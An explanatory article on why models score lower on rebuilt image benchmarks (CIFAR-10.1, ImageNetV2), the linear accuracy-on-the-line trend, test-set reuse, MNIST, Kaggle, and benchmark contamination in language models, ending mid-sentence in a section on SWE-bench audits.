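# Accuracy drops on rebuilt test sets and the linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy

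## Test accuracy, distribution shift and the two findings

Machine learning researchers measure progress on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of labelled examples on which anyone can score and compare models. A benchmark score is useful mostly as a prediction of how a model will do on new data. If a model names 90% of the test photographs correctly, one hopes that it will name about 90% of other photographs of the same sort. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this directly by repeating the procedures behind two of the best-known image benchmarks to collect new test images, then running existing models on them. The scores fell by far more than chance would explain, but the models kept almost the same order, and each new score was close to a linear function of the old one. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues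 (2021) found the same kind of line under many other changes of data. The pattern is now called accuracy-on-the-line.

### What a test score estimates

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks, whose output depends on a very large number of adjustable parameters. Training automatically adjusts those parameters until the network correctly labels most of the examples in a training set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes the whole field as depending on one simple trick, splitting the data in two. Researchers may do what they like with one part, the training set. They score the finished classifier on the other part, the test set, and its accuracy is the share of test examples it labels correctly.

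Splitting the data into training and test sets is necessary because a model can score highly on the training set through memorization alone. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a student who memorizes the answers to past exam papers. She gets full marks if the same questions come up again but may not be able to answer new ones.

The quantity of interest is a classifier's accuracy on all the inputs of a given kind that it might receive. Theorists suppose a probability distribution D over pairs of an input x and its correct label y. The accuracy of a classifier f on D is the probability that f(x) = y for a pair drawn from D. Nobody can calculate this number, because nobody can write D down. For photographs of dogs and trucks, D is an idealisation, and the nearest thing to a definition of it is the procedure used to collect and label the pictures. The test set,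 n pairs assumed to be drawn independently from D, stands in for D.

Once the classifier is fixed, each test example is like one toss of a biased coin that lands heads when the predicted label is right. Test accuracy is the proportion of heads, and it estimates the probability of heads, which is the classifier's true accuracy a. With n test examples, the estimate has a standard deviation of √(a(1 − a)/n), which is largest when a is one half and so never exceeds √(0.25/n). The formula doesn't depend on the size of the population the examples are drawn from. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification*, about 2,500 examples bring one standard deviation down to one percentage point. Using 10,000 examples halves that. Since a 95% interval reaches about two standard deviations to either side, 10,000 examples give an interval of at most about plus or minus one point.

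Recht and colleagues get the same figure from an exact calculation, and at most plus or minus two points at 99.99% confidence. The interval is narrower at higher accuracies. With the same 10,000 examples, the uncertainty at 90% accuracy is about 0.6 points. Their new ImageNet test set has 10,000 images, and the best model in their study scored about 11 points lower on it than on the old set. The old set has 50,000 images, so its sampling error is even smaller. Sampling error alone cannot explain a drop that large.

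The comparison with a coin holds only if the classifier does not depend on the test examples. Training makes a classifier depend on the training set, so training accuracy is a biased estimate. Researchers can also make classifiers depend on the test set, though more mildly, when they spend years keeping the model variants that score best on it.

### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 dates from 2009 and contains 60,000 colour images of only 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image belongs to one of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The images come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures that an earlier project gathered by entering some 75,000 nouns into internet search engines. Many of those pictures have little or nothing to do with the noun used to find them, so the makers of CIFAR-10 paid students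 to pick out the ones that showed the class, checked the students' choices and removed near-duplicates.

ImageNet is much larger. The full database holds more than 14 million images in almost 22,000 classes, which follow the noun hierarchy of WordNet, a lexical database of English. The benchmark is a subset with some additional images, from a yearly competition that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) document in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The 2012 version has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. People who say a model was "trained on ImageNet" usually mean this benchmark, as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), another textbook, notes.

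The ImageNet team collected candidate images for each class by querying image search engines with the class's synonyms in several languages. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, were then shown a set of candidates with the definition of one class and marked the images that contained it. An image entered the dataset if enough workers agreed. The number required varied by class because, as Russakovsky and colleagues explain, it takes more votes to confirm that an image shows a Burmese cat than to confirm that it shows a cat.

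The ImageNet organisers never released the labels of the 100,000 test images. Most papers therefore report accuracy on the 50,000 validation images, and in work on rebuilt benchmarks "the ImageNet test set" generally means the validation set. According to Recht and colleagues, the validation images come almost entirely from the photo site Flickr, while the training images come from several search engines. So even the original benchmark does not quite meet the usual assumption that training and test examples come from the same distribution.

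Each ImageNet picture has a single label, though it may show several objects from the list. The competition therefore let an algorithm submit more than one guess. Top-1 accuracy counts an image as correct only if the model's first choice matches the label. Top-5 accuracy counts it as correct if any of the model's five highest-ranked choices matches. The best ImageNet model in the 2019 study had a top-1 accuracy of 83% and a top-5 accuracy of 96% on the original images. "Accuracy" without a qualifier means top-1.

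### Distribution shift and the older theory

Data are in-distribution (ID) for a model if they come from the same distribution as the training data for its task, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different one. ID accuracy is accuracy on held-out ID examples. A distribution shift is the change from the ID distribution to the OOD distribution.

Distribution shift covers very different cases. Adding artificial fog to the test images is a shift, and so is testing on photographs from wildlife cameras in different places from the ones used for training. Collecting new test data by the original recipe also counts, even if nobody can easily say what changed. Researchers in this area therefore call rebuilt test sets out-of-distribution, although the people who built them did their best to make them in-distribution.

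Without some assumption about how the two distributions relate, training on one gives no reason to expect anything in particular on the other. The older theory, from a field with the name domain adaptation, assumes that the distributions are close. Its guarantees have the general form

|acc(f, D) − acc(f, D′)| ≤ d(D, D′),

where acc(f, D) is the accuracy of classifier f on distribution D, and d is a measure of distance between distributions. For one choice of d the proof takes a few lines. Let d be the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any single event. "The classifier returns the right label" is such an event. Its probability is acc(f, D) under the one distribution and acc(f, D′) under the other, so the two accuracies cannot differ by more than d.

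Ben-David and colleagues developed a finer version, in which the error on the new distribution is at most the sum of the error on the old one, a divergence between the two distributions of inputs, and the combined error of the best single classifier for both. The last term covers cases where the inputs look alike but the task has changed. If no classifier does well on both distributions, training on the old one cannot be expected to yield a good classifier for the new one. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reviews this version and its successors.

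These inequalities limit the gap but don't imply any trend within that limit. If d is 0.15, a model with 90% ID accuracy can have any OOD accuracy from 75% to 100%, and a model with 85% ID accuracy can have any from 70% to 100%, so the model with higher ID accuracy may do better or much worse on OOD data. Even models with the same ID accuracy can differ widely in OOD accuracy, and under some shifts they do. Miller and colleagues observe that a bound of this type makes OOD accuracy predictable only when d is close to zero, which forces OOD accuracy to be nearly equal to ID accuracy. On the rebuilt test sets, OOD accuracy was clearly lower than ID accuracy but still almost exactly predictable from it, a pattern that the theory allows but gives no reason to expect.

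### The probit scale and R²

To look for a trend, researchers plot each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. In raw percentages, a straight line can hold only over a limited range, because accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100%. Recht et al. and Miller et al. both found that straight lines fit better after a probit transform of both axes.

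The transform replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Φ⁻¹(a) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability a. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. This stretches the ends of the scale. The step from 97% to 98% becomes about seven times as long as the step from 50% to 51%, which seems reasonable because it removes a third of the remaining errors.

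As an invented example, take a new test set that lowers every model by exactly 0.5 on the probit scale:

| ID accuracy | Probit value | Probit value on the new set | OOD accuracy | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.5 | 31% | 19 |
| 84% | 1 | 0.5 | 69% | 15 |
| 97.7% | 2 | 1.5 | 93.3% | 4.4 |

On the probit scale, the three models lie exactly on a line of slope 1, so each loses the same amount. In percentage points, the loss shrinks from 19 to about 4 as the models become more accurate. Someone who looked only at percentages might conclude that the most accurate model is unusually robust, though it has no such advantage on the probit scale. Any claim that a model does better than the trend therefore depends partly on the scale used.

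R² measures how closely points follow a fitted line. To calculate it, one divides the sum of the points' squared vertical distances from the line by the sum of their squared vertical distances from their average, then subtracts the result from one. A value of 1 means every point is on the line, and a value of 0 means the line fits the points no better than their average does. R² does not measure the size of the drop, so it can be exactly 1 even when accuracy drops, as it is in the table.

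A trend with a high R² can still have large exceptions. If the middle model in the table scored 79% on the new set instead of 69%, it would move from 0.5 to 0.8 on the probit scale. The best line through the three points would still have an R² of 0.97, although the model would be six percentage points above the line's value of 73%. When models vary widely in accuracy, differences that would matter a great deal to a user barely change R². Published fits are often tighter, with an R² of 0.996 for Miller and colleagues' 219 ImageNet models, but the same caution applies to them.

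### The two findings

The first finding is that accuracy falls on rebuilt test sets, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Sampling error explains about one point of the drop, and the rest needs another explanation because the new sets were meant to follow the original procedure. Researchers may have tuned their models to the old test examples over the years, or the new images may be harder, have worse labels or have been filtered differently. The second finding is a linear trend in which a model's ID accuracy nearly determines its OOD accuracy, which is lower. The trend holds for models as different as deep networks and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training examples. It is unclear why such different methods lose accuracy in the same pattern, or under which shifts they stop doing so. It is also unclear how reliably the trend, where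 it holds, can predict the accuracy of a model that nobody has tested on the new data.

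## How the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets were rebuilt and how far accuracy fell

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues started with CIFAR-10, the smaller benchmark. For *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), they collected about 2,000 new images and ran 30 existing models on them. The 2019 study covered both benchmarks, with 34 models on CIFAR-10 and 67 on ImageNet. The new test sets are called CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2.

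The team built new test sets by repeating the original procedure, because they knew of no second random test set that the makers of either benchmark had kept hidden. If one had been hidden for ten years, any drop in accuracy on it beyond sampling error would have come from tuning to the public test set. A lower score on a rebuilt set, however, may only mean that the procedure was repeated imperfectly.

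### The parts of a score difference

Let S be the old test set, drawn from distribution D, and S′ the new one, drawn from D′. For any one classifier, the drop in accuracy splits into three terms:

acc(S) − acc(S′) = [acc(S) − acc(D)] + [acc(D) − acc(D′)] + [acc(D′) − acc(S′)].

Recht and colleagues write this with error rates in place of accuracies, which only flips the signs. They call acc(S) − acc(D) the adaptivity gap, the part of the old score that comes from researchers having tuned models to those particular test images. The distribution gap, acc(D) − acc(D′), is the part that comes from systematic differences between the old and new images. The remaining term, acc(D′) − acc(S′), is the sampling error on the new images.

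Suppose a model scores 95% on the old test set and 87.5% on the new one, and would score 94% on unlimited images from D and 88% on unlimited images from D′. The 7.5-point drop then consists of 1 point of adaptivity (95 − 94), 6 points of distribution gap (94 − 88) and 0.5 points of sampling error (88 − 87.5). Only the two test-set scores can be observed, so nobody can divide a single model's drop this way.

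Across many models, each term would produce a different pattern. Sampling error could lower all the scores together, since every model is scored on the same images, but with thousands of images it should rarely exceed about a point. An adaptivity gap should be larger for newer models, whose designers had more years of old test scores to learn from. Scores on the new test set would then level off while scores on the old one kept rising. A distribution gap would affect old and new models alike, and its size would change if researchers chose the test images differently, even with the same models.

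### The new CIFAR-10 images

Every CIFAR-10 image has an exact copy in Tiny Images, filed under the keyword used to search for it. The team looked up every image's keyword and listed the 25 most common for each class. These 250 keywords cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10. Matching them was important because some classes contain an unusual mix of images. The most common keyword for airplanes is "stealth bomber", so a new set with an ordinary mix of airliners would have been a different test.

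Two of the authors then took over the roles of the original staff. One acted as the student labeller, following the original instruction sheet. For each keyword, this author looked through the existing CIFAR-10 images and picked similar ones from the unused pictures in Tiny Images, which produced about 9,000 candidates. The other acted as the researchers who had checked the students' work, and threw out images that were unclear or broke the rules, some of which are a matter of judgement.

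The team drew a random sample from the remaining candidates, giving each keyword the same share as in CIFAR-10. They removed near-duplicates within the new set and images that closely resembled an old training or test image. They stopped at about 2,000 images because some keywords had few good pictures left, and using up the last of them could have made the new set harder. "Alley cat", which makes up less than 0.3% of CIFAR-10, was the only keyword for which they had to go through every available picture. With 2,000 images, an accuracy of 90% has a 95% confidence interval from 88.6% to 91.3%. Nobody ran a classifier on the images until the set was complete.

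### The new ImageNet images

For ImageNet, the team modeled the new test set on the validation set and searched Flickr, its main source, for each WordNet synonym of a class. At first they accepted only photos taken and uploaded between 11 July 2012 and 11 July 2013, the year after the final release of the benchmark data. They did not search the original period, which would have avoided any change over time, because most of the good pictures from it might already have been in ImageNet.

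They sorted the results by upload date rather than by Flickr's "relevance" ranking, which may rely on a model trained on ImageNet and so favour pictures that such models recognise. For classes with too few usable images, they widened the search in steps, for example by allowing a second year of photos or translating the search words. They collected 208,145 candidates in total.

As in the original ImageNet project, Mechanical Turk workers marked the images that showed a given class, in grids of 48. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who marked it is the image's selection frequency. Each grid also contained at least six images from the original validation set, not identified as such, so the team could compare selection frequencies for old and new images judged by the same workers. They needed this comparison because the ImageNet papers don't report how many votes each class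 required, and nobody could rehire the original workforce in 2018.

The main version of the new test set matches the old set's selection frequencies within each class. These frequencies vary widely between classes. Images of African elephants tend to have frequencies of 0.8 or more, while those for "nail" are lower because many workers thought the word meant a fingernail rather than the fastener. For each class, the team sorted the old images into five bins by selection frequency (0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4 and so on) and drew ten new images in the same proportions. When a bin had too few new images, they drew from the next higher one. This affected 0.8% of the images and should have made the set slightly easier.

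The authors then checked every image by eye next to old images of the same class. They replaced wrong labels, unclear pictures and near-duplicates, and repeated this for 33 rounds, until nothing more needed changing. In one round they found that about half of the great white sharks were museum models or statues, so they swapped some of them for live sharks. Such choices are subjective, but they did not cause the drop in accuracy. The team later tested a ResNet, a common type of network, on the saved intermediate versions and found that the review had raised its accuracy by about 4 points.

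### How far accuracy fell

The table gives results for twelve of the models. Most are convolutional networks, which detect the same small visual patterns anywhere in an image. Random features and Fisher vectors are older methods. The last two columns give the accuracy the fitted line predicts for each model and the model's rank on the old and new sets.

| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Accuracy on the line | Rank, old → new |
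|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 93.6% | 1 → 1 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 89.4% | 16 → 14 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 85.3% | 23 → 24 |
| cudaconvnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 | 76.9% | 30 → 30 |
| Random features, best version | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 72.0% | 31 → 31 |
| Random features, weakest version | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 | 68.1% | 34 → 34 |
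| **ImageNet** | | | | | |
| PNASNet, large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 71.8% | 1 → 3 |
| NASNet-A, large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 71.4% | 4 → 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 66.7% | 21 → 21 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 62.2% | 43 → 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 42.5% | 64 → 64 |
| Fisher vectors, best version | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 18.8% | 65 → 65 |

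Every model lost accuracy on the rebuilt test sets. On CIFAR-10, the drops ranged from 2.9 to 15.4 points. On ImageNet, the convolutional networks lost 10.3 to 13.6 points, and the three Fisher-vector models, which had much lower accuracy to begin with, lost 6.2 to 11.0. The best ImageNet model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%. The winner of the 2013 ImageNet competition had scored 89% and the 2014 winner 93%, so Recht and colleagues compare the loss to about five years of progress.

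The order hardly changed. No model moved more than five places on ImageNet or more than four on CIFAR-10, and the changes were mostly between models with very similar scores. The fitted lines, in percentages, are

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the original ImageNet test set, so the linear fit gives 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7% on the new one. Its actual score was 67.0%. The 95% confidence intervals for the slope are 1.63 to 1.76 for CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 for ImageNet. Both are entirely above 1, so an extra percentage point on the old test set went with more than an extra point on the new one.

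The CIFAR-10 line also predicted accuracy fairly well for models that were not used to fit it. Recht and colleagues fitted the line in 2018, with a slope of 1.62 and an intercept of −65.5. The 2019 study added five networks trained with AutoAugment, a method that searches for useful ways to distort the training images. For four of the five, the 2018 line comes within one point of the accuracy measured on the new test set. For the best network, it predicts 93.9%, which is 1.6 points too low.

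Some training methods also improved accuracy on the new images more than expected from the linear trend. Cutout, which blanks out a square in each training image, raised one network's accuracy by 0.12 points on the original test set and by about 1.5 points on the new one. The larger gain amounts to only about 30 images on a test set of this size.

Lines fitted to raw percentages fit poorly at low accuracies. The weakest Fisher-vector model scored 21.2% on the old ImageNet set and 15.0% on the new one, where the line predicts 3.3%. The main ImageNet plot omits the Fisher-vector models. On the probit scale, a single line fits all 67 models well.

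Recht and colleagues conclude from the slopes that robustness improves with accuracy, but this also depends on the scale. On CIFAR-10, the best model lost 2.9 percentage points and the weakest lost 15.4, which seems to support the claim. But the best model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the weakest model's about doubled, from 16.7% to 32.1%. On the probit scale, the two lost nearly the same amount, about 0.45 and 0.50. On ImageNet, PNASNet lost slightly more than AlexNet on that scale, 0.36 against 0.31.

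### Causes that the authors tested

The team tested several possible causes of the drops, mostly on CIFAR-10, where retraining a network is cheap.

- Near-duplicates could have inflated the old scores. About 800 of the 10,000 old test images closely resemble a training image, and most models get nearly all of them right. For a model with 93% accuracy, let a be its accuracy on the other 92% of the images. Then 0.93 = 0.92a + 0.08, so a is 92.4%. Near-duplicates therefore explain about 0.6 points of a drop of 8 or more.
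- The training settings might have suited only the old test set. The team retrained a VGG network with many combinations of learning rate, dropout and weight decay, three settings that strongly affect test accuracy. The best combination raised its new accuracy from 85.3% to 85.8%.
- The new CIFAR-10 set had too few ships, 8% instead of 10%. In a version with exactly equal classes, weaker models gained around 0.3 points and the drop of the best model did not change.
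- The new images might have had wrong labels. The authors looked at the CIFAR-10 images that every model got wrong and found the labels correct and the objects recognisable.

The team used cross-validation to test more directly whether the old test images were unusual. They divided the CIFAR-10 training images into five parts, tested on each part in turn, and added the official test images to the training data. A Wide ResNet scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the five held-out parts, about the same as on the official test set, compared with 89.7% on the new images. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 had a top-5 accuracy of about 92.6% on each of five held-out parts, 92.5% on the validation set, and 84.7% on the new set. So other images from the original collections were no harder than the official test images. This is evidence against an adaptivity gap, but it is not conclusive because researchers also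 choose settings that work well on the training images.

The authors also trained networks to tell old CIFAR-10 test images from new ones. The best was right 53.1% of the time, and its confidence interval included the 50% expected from guessing. This rules out an obvious visual difference, such as a change in colour or sharpness, but not a subtle one, because the networks had only 3,200 images to learn from. Adding half of the new images to the training data also made little difference.

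That leaves the distribution gap as the authors' main hypothesis. They suspect small differences in how people selected the images.

### Three ImageNet test sets from one pool

To see how much selection matters, the team drew three test sets of 10,000 images from the same pool of Flickr candidates. MatchedFrequency, the main version, matches the selection frequencies of the old images. Threshold0.7 contains ten images per class, drawn from those that at least 70% of workers had selected. TopImages contains the ten images per class with the highest selection frequency. The team reviewed all three sets by hand to remove wrong labels.

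| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy, in points | Average change in top-5 accuracy, in points | Top-1 accuracy of ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original validation set | 0.71 | – | – | 78.3% |
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 | 67.0% |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 | 75.3% |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 | 80.3% |

Average top-1 accuracy is about 14 points higher on TopImages than on MatchedFrequency. Adaptivity cannot explain the difference, because the models are the same and nobody had tuned them to either set. Sampling error accounts for a point or two at most. The photos in both sets share a source, a period and a group of workers. Only the rule for choosing among the candidate photos differs, so changing that rule alone can move accuracy by this much. The change is about as large as the difference between the best and worst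 convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and two small networks designed to match it.

On all three sets, the new scores still follow a line closely, so the selection rule changes the size of the drop but the trend stays linear. An "ImageNetV2 accuracy" is therefore ambiguous unless the reader knows which version was used. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, includes all three.

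The experiment does not prove that selection caused the 11.8-point drop on MatchedFrequency. The team built that set to match the selection frequencies of the old images, and its average frequency is slightly higher. If selection frequency fully captured how hard an image is for a model, accuracy should have stayed about the same.

Recht and colleagues also grouped old and new images by how often workers had selected them and compared accuracy within each group. Models did worse on the new images in every group, by 5 to 10 points at the lowest and highest selection frequencies and by about 20 points in the middle. One possible reason is that a frequency based on about ten workers is noisy, which could have biased the matching of new images to old ones.

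## Whether repeated use or leakage of the old test explains the drop

Adaptive overfitting, the gradual tuning of models to a reused test set, was the obvious possible explanation for the drop in accuracy on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. Researchers had been comparing models on the original test sets for almost ten years.

### How reuse inflates scores

Picking the best of many models by their test scores is enough to inflate the reported accuracy somewhat. Suppose a hundred models all have a true accuracy of 90%. On 10,000 test images, their scores vary around 90% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and if their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 90.75%. Publishing only that result overstates the model's accuracy by about three quarters of a point. With a million such models, the expected inflation is only about 1.5 points, because it grows roughly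 as √(log k / n) for k models and n test examples.

Test scores inflate much faster if people use them to decide how to combine models. For example, suppose 1,000 classifiers answer 10,000 yes-or-no test questions at random. If someone reverses the answers of every classifier that scores below 50%, they will all score slightly above 50%, and their majority vote will be right on about 60% of the test questions. On new questions, the vote will be right only about half the time. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019), this kind of strategy can bias the score by as much as √(k/n), where k is the number of models and n is the number of test questions. If people did this in practice, test scores would quickly become unreliable.

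If adaptive overfitting had grown over the years, it would have flattened the line relating new scores to old ones. Suppose the best score on the old test rises from 85% to 95% over a decade, and 4 of those 10 points come from tuning to the test images. Accuracy on fresh images from the same source would then rise by only about 6 points, giving the line a slope of about 0.6.

The measured slopes were instead 1.69 on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 on ImageNet, which is strong evidence against a large adaptivity gap that grew over time. The evidence against a small growing gap is weaker, because harder images alone can push the slope above 1 when accuracy is measured in percentages. A little overfitting could have lowered a slope that would otherwise have been steeper.

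Recht and colleagues also concede that the slope cannot be used to detect inflation that is the same for every model. If tuning had added 3 points to every old score, the whole line would be lower, but its slope would not change. Detecting such uniform inflation would probably require new test examples from exactly the same distribution as the old ones, and two other studies from 2019 had examples that came close to meeting this requirement.

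### The lost MNIST digits

MNIST, created in 1994, is a benchmark of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits. Its makers prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed the lost digits from the original archive of handwriting. The published description left out many details of how to crop, resize and centre the digits, so they adjusted their procedure until its output nearly matched the published training images, with only 147 of the 60,000 still off by a pixel.

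Nobody could have tuned a model to the 50,000 missing digits. The table gives error rates for models trained on the original training set.

| Model | Public 10,000 test digits | The same digits, reconstructed | The 50,000 lost digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 2.94% | 3.19% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.47% | 1.80% |
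| LeNet-5, an early convolutional network | 0.82% | 0.81% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.42% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Best model in the study, a combination of three networks | 0.24% | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Error rates on the public digits and their reconstructed copies are nearly identical, so the reconstruction made almost no difference. Every model in the table did worse on the lost digits, by 0.08 to 0.41 points, which is roughly what a small, constant inflation would produce. Yadav and Bottou conclude that overuse did damage the test set, but far less than people feared. Mania and colleagues describe the same study as finding no overfitting.

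The difference may also be partly luck, if the 10,000 public digits happen to be a little easy. LeNet-5 made 82 errors on them, compared with the 108 expected from its error rate on the lost digits, a gap of a little more than two standard deviations. The public digits are also not quite a random sample of the 60,000. Almost half came from 48 writers, all Census Bureau employees with very clean handwriting, although such easy digits add little to any model's error rate.

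Whatever the cause, the drop on MNIST is much smaller than the drops on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Models make so few errors on MNIST that relative changes in error rate are a fairer comparison than changes in accuracy. Error rates in the table rose by 8% to 43%, whereas on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 set they roughly doubled or tripled.

The models also stayed in nearly the same order, with small changes such as VGG-11 and ResNet-18 swapping ranks. Yadav and Bottou attribute this to everyone comparing models on the same examples. Suppose one classifier makes 200 errors on 10,000 digits and another makes 170. On 40 digits only the first is wrong, and on 10 only the second. A split this uneven is so unlikely by chance that the comparison would still be valid at 95% confidence even if it were one of 4,545 such comparisons. The error rates themselves become unreliable much sooner. After 50 experiments,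 the first classifier's 2% error rate is uncertain by half a percentage point, which is more than the difference between the two classifiers. A heavily reused test set can therefore still rank models correctly when it no longer gives their exact accuracy.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, divides each test set into a public and a private part, usually at random. Entrants submit predictions for the whole test set without knowing which examples are in which part. They see only their public scores until the competition ends, when the private scores decide the winner. A random split creates no distribution gap, so the difference between the two scores directly estimates the adaptivity gap, including any part that is the same for every model.

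*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. The score was plain accuracy in 34 of them, and in all but one of those, the line through the submissions ran close to the diagonal, where public and private accuracy are equal. The most popular, on predicting voting outcomes, had 35,247 submissions and showed no visible gap between the two.

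Overfitting should be worst among the top entries, so the team looked separately at the 10% with the highest public scores. In two of the four largest competitions scored by accuracy, these entries still had about the same public and private accuracy. In the other two, private accuracy differed from public accuracy by about a percentage point, lower in one and higher in the other.

In most competitions, the gap averaged over all submissions was between −2 and +2 points, and these averages were spread evenly around zero. The five competitions with larger gaps all had design problems. The organisers of the one with the largest gap confirmed that its split was not random. Another took its roughly 4,000 test examples from only seven people, and the remaining three each had a public or private part of 90 to 209 examples.

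Roelofs and colleagues then calculated, for each submission, how often a random split would produce a gap as large as the one observed. Large gaps were more common than chance would predict, especially among the top 10% of submissions. This may be partly because many entrants submitted similar models, which the calculation does not account for, but some mild overfitting probably did occur. With hundreds of thousands of test examples, even a gap too small to matter can be statistically significant.

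*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a study of fifteen years of competitions, is more pessimistic and warns that entrants can easily overfit the public leaderboard. But half of its plots show the competitions with the largest gaps, so the plots are weak evidence of how often this happens. The Kaggle evidence is also a limited guide to ImageNet and CIFAR-10 because Kaggle entrants never see the test labels, whereas anyone can download CIFAR-10's test labels and check a model against them as often as they like.

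Roelofs and colleagues suggest that accuracy competitions use at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting. Some well-known tests are far smaller. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition built on abstract visual puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024 and acknowledged the risk of overfitting. If a model solves half of such tasks on average, its score on 100 of them has a standard deviation of 5 points, so the luckiest of 100 equally good, independent entries would score about 12 points too high.

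### Why reuse did so little harm

One explanation is that researchers use only a little of the information in test scores. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a leaderboard that reports a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. The vote of random classifiers would fail on such a leaderboard because hardly any of them would beat the best score so far, so nobody would learn which ones to reverse. Researchers may unintentionally follow a similar rule if they build only on models that set a new record. However, *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the test set is small.

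Researchers also try only a narrow range of models, which may keep them from overfitting the test set by much. A neural network can in principle represent an enormous number of functions, including one that has memorised the test answers. But researchers train their networks with similar algorithms on the same training images and discard those that fit the training data badly.

Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that they make similar mistakes. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. Luck therefore raises or lowers the models' scores together, which makes it harder for one model to outscore the others by luck alone.

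Mania and colleagues measured the effect of this similarity by calculating how many models one could test on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with a 95% probability that every score is accurate to within one percentage point. The number is 257,397 if similarity is ignored, and about four times that if the 85% agreement is taken into account. It rises to around 100 million if one also assumes that some images are easy for every model and that errors on the rest are independent. All these figures apply to models chosen before looking at any test scores. When people choose each model in response to earlier results, the calculation has to cover every model they might have tried, so they can test far fewer models with the same guarantee.

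The number of classes may matter too. A random guess among 1,000 classes is almost always wrong, so its score reveals very little about the labels. Mania and colleagues expect that several of these explanations are true at once. Recht and colleagues considered two, limited feedback and the narrow range of models, and found little in their own data to favour either.

### Leakage into the training data of language models

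All of these protections assume that the test examples stay out of the training data. Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, which may include the questions and answers of public benchmarks. This is called contamination. A contaminated model can score well by recalling answers, even if the test set is large and people have rarely looked at the scores. Contamination also inflates some models' scores more than others, because their training data differ.

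In 2024, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt GSM8K, a popular test of grade-school arithmetic, by writing new problems in the same style. They matched the new set, GSM1k, to the old one on properties such as the number of steps in the solution and how often people could solve the problems. Several families of models did worse on the new problems at almost every model size, which suggests that they had overfitted to GSM8K. The leading models of the time lost little or no accuracy, and even the overfitted models could solve many of the new problems.

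Zhang and colleagues also measured how likely each model was to generate the text of the GSM8K problems. Models that were more likely to generate it tended to lose more accuracy on GSM1k. The relationship was only moderate, so memorisation of the exact problems probably explains only part of the drop. Training on close imitations of a test can also raise a model's score, even if the model was never trained on the test itself.

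### The audits of SWE-bench

More recent evidence comes from programming. SWE-bench takes real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report and the code as it was before the fix, and must write a fix that passes tests it does not see. In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, which contains the 500 problems that experts judged sound out of 1,699 they reviewed for the company. Both the projects and the benchmark are public, so the correct fixes are easy to find online.

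OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published that February, reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

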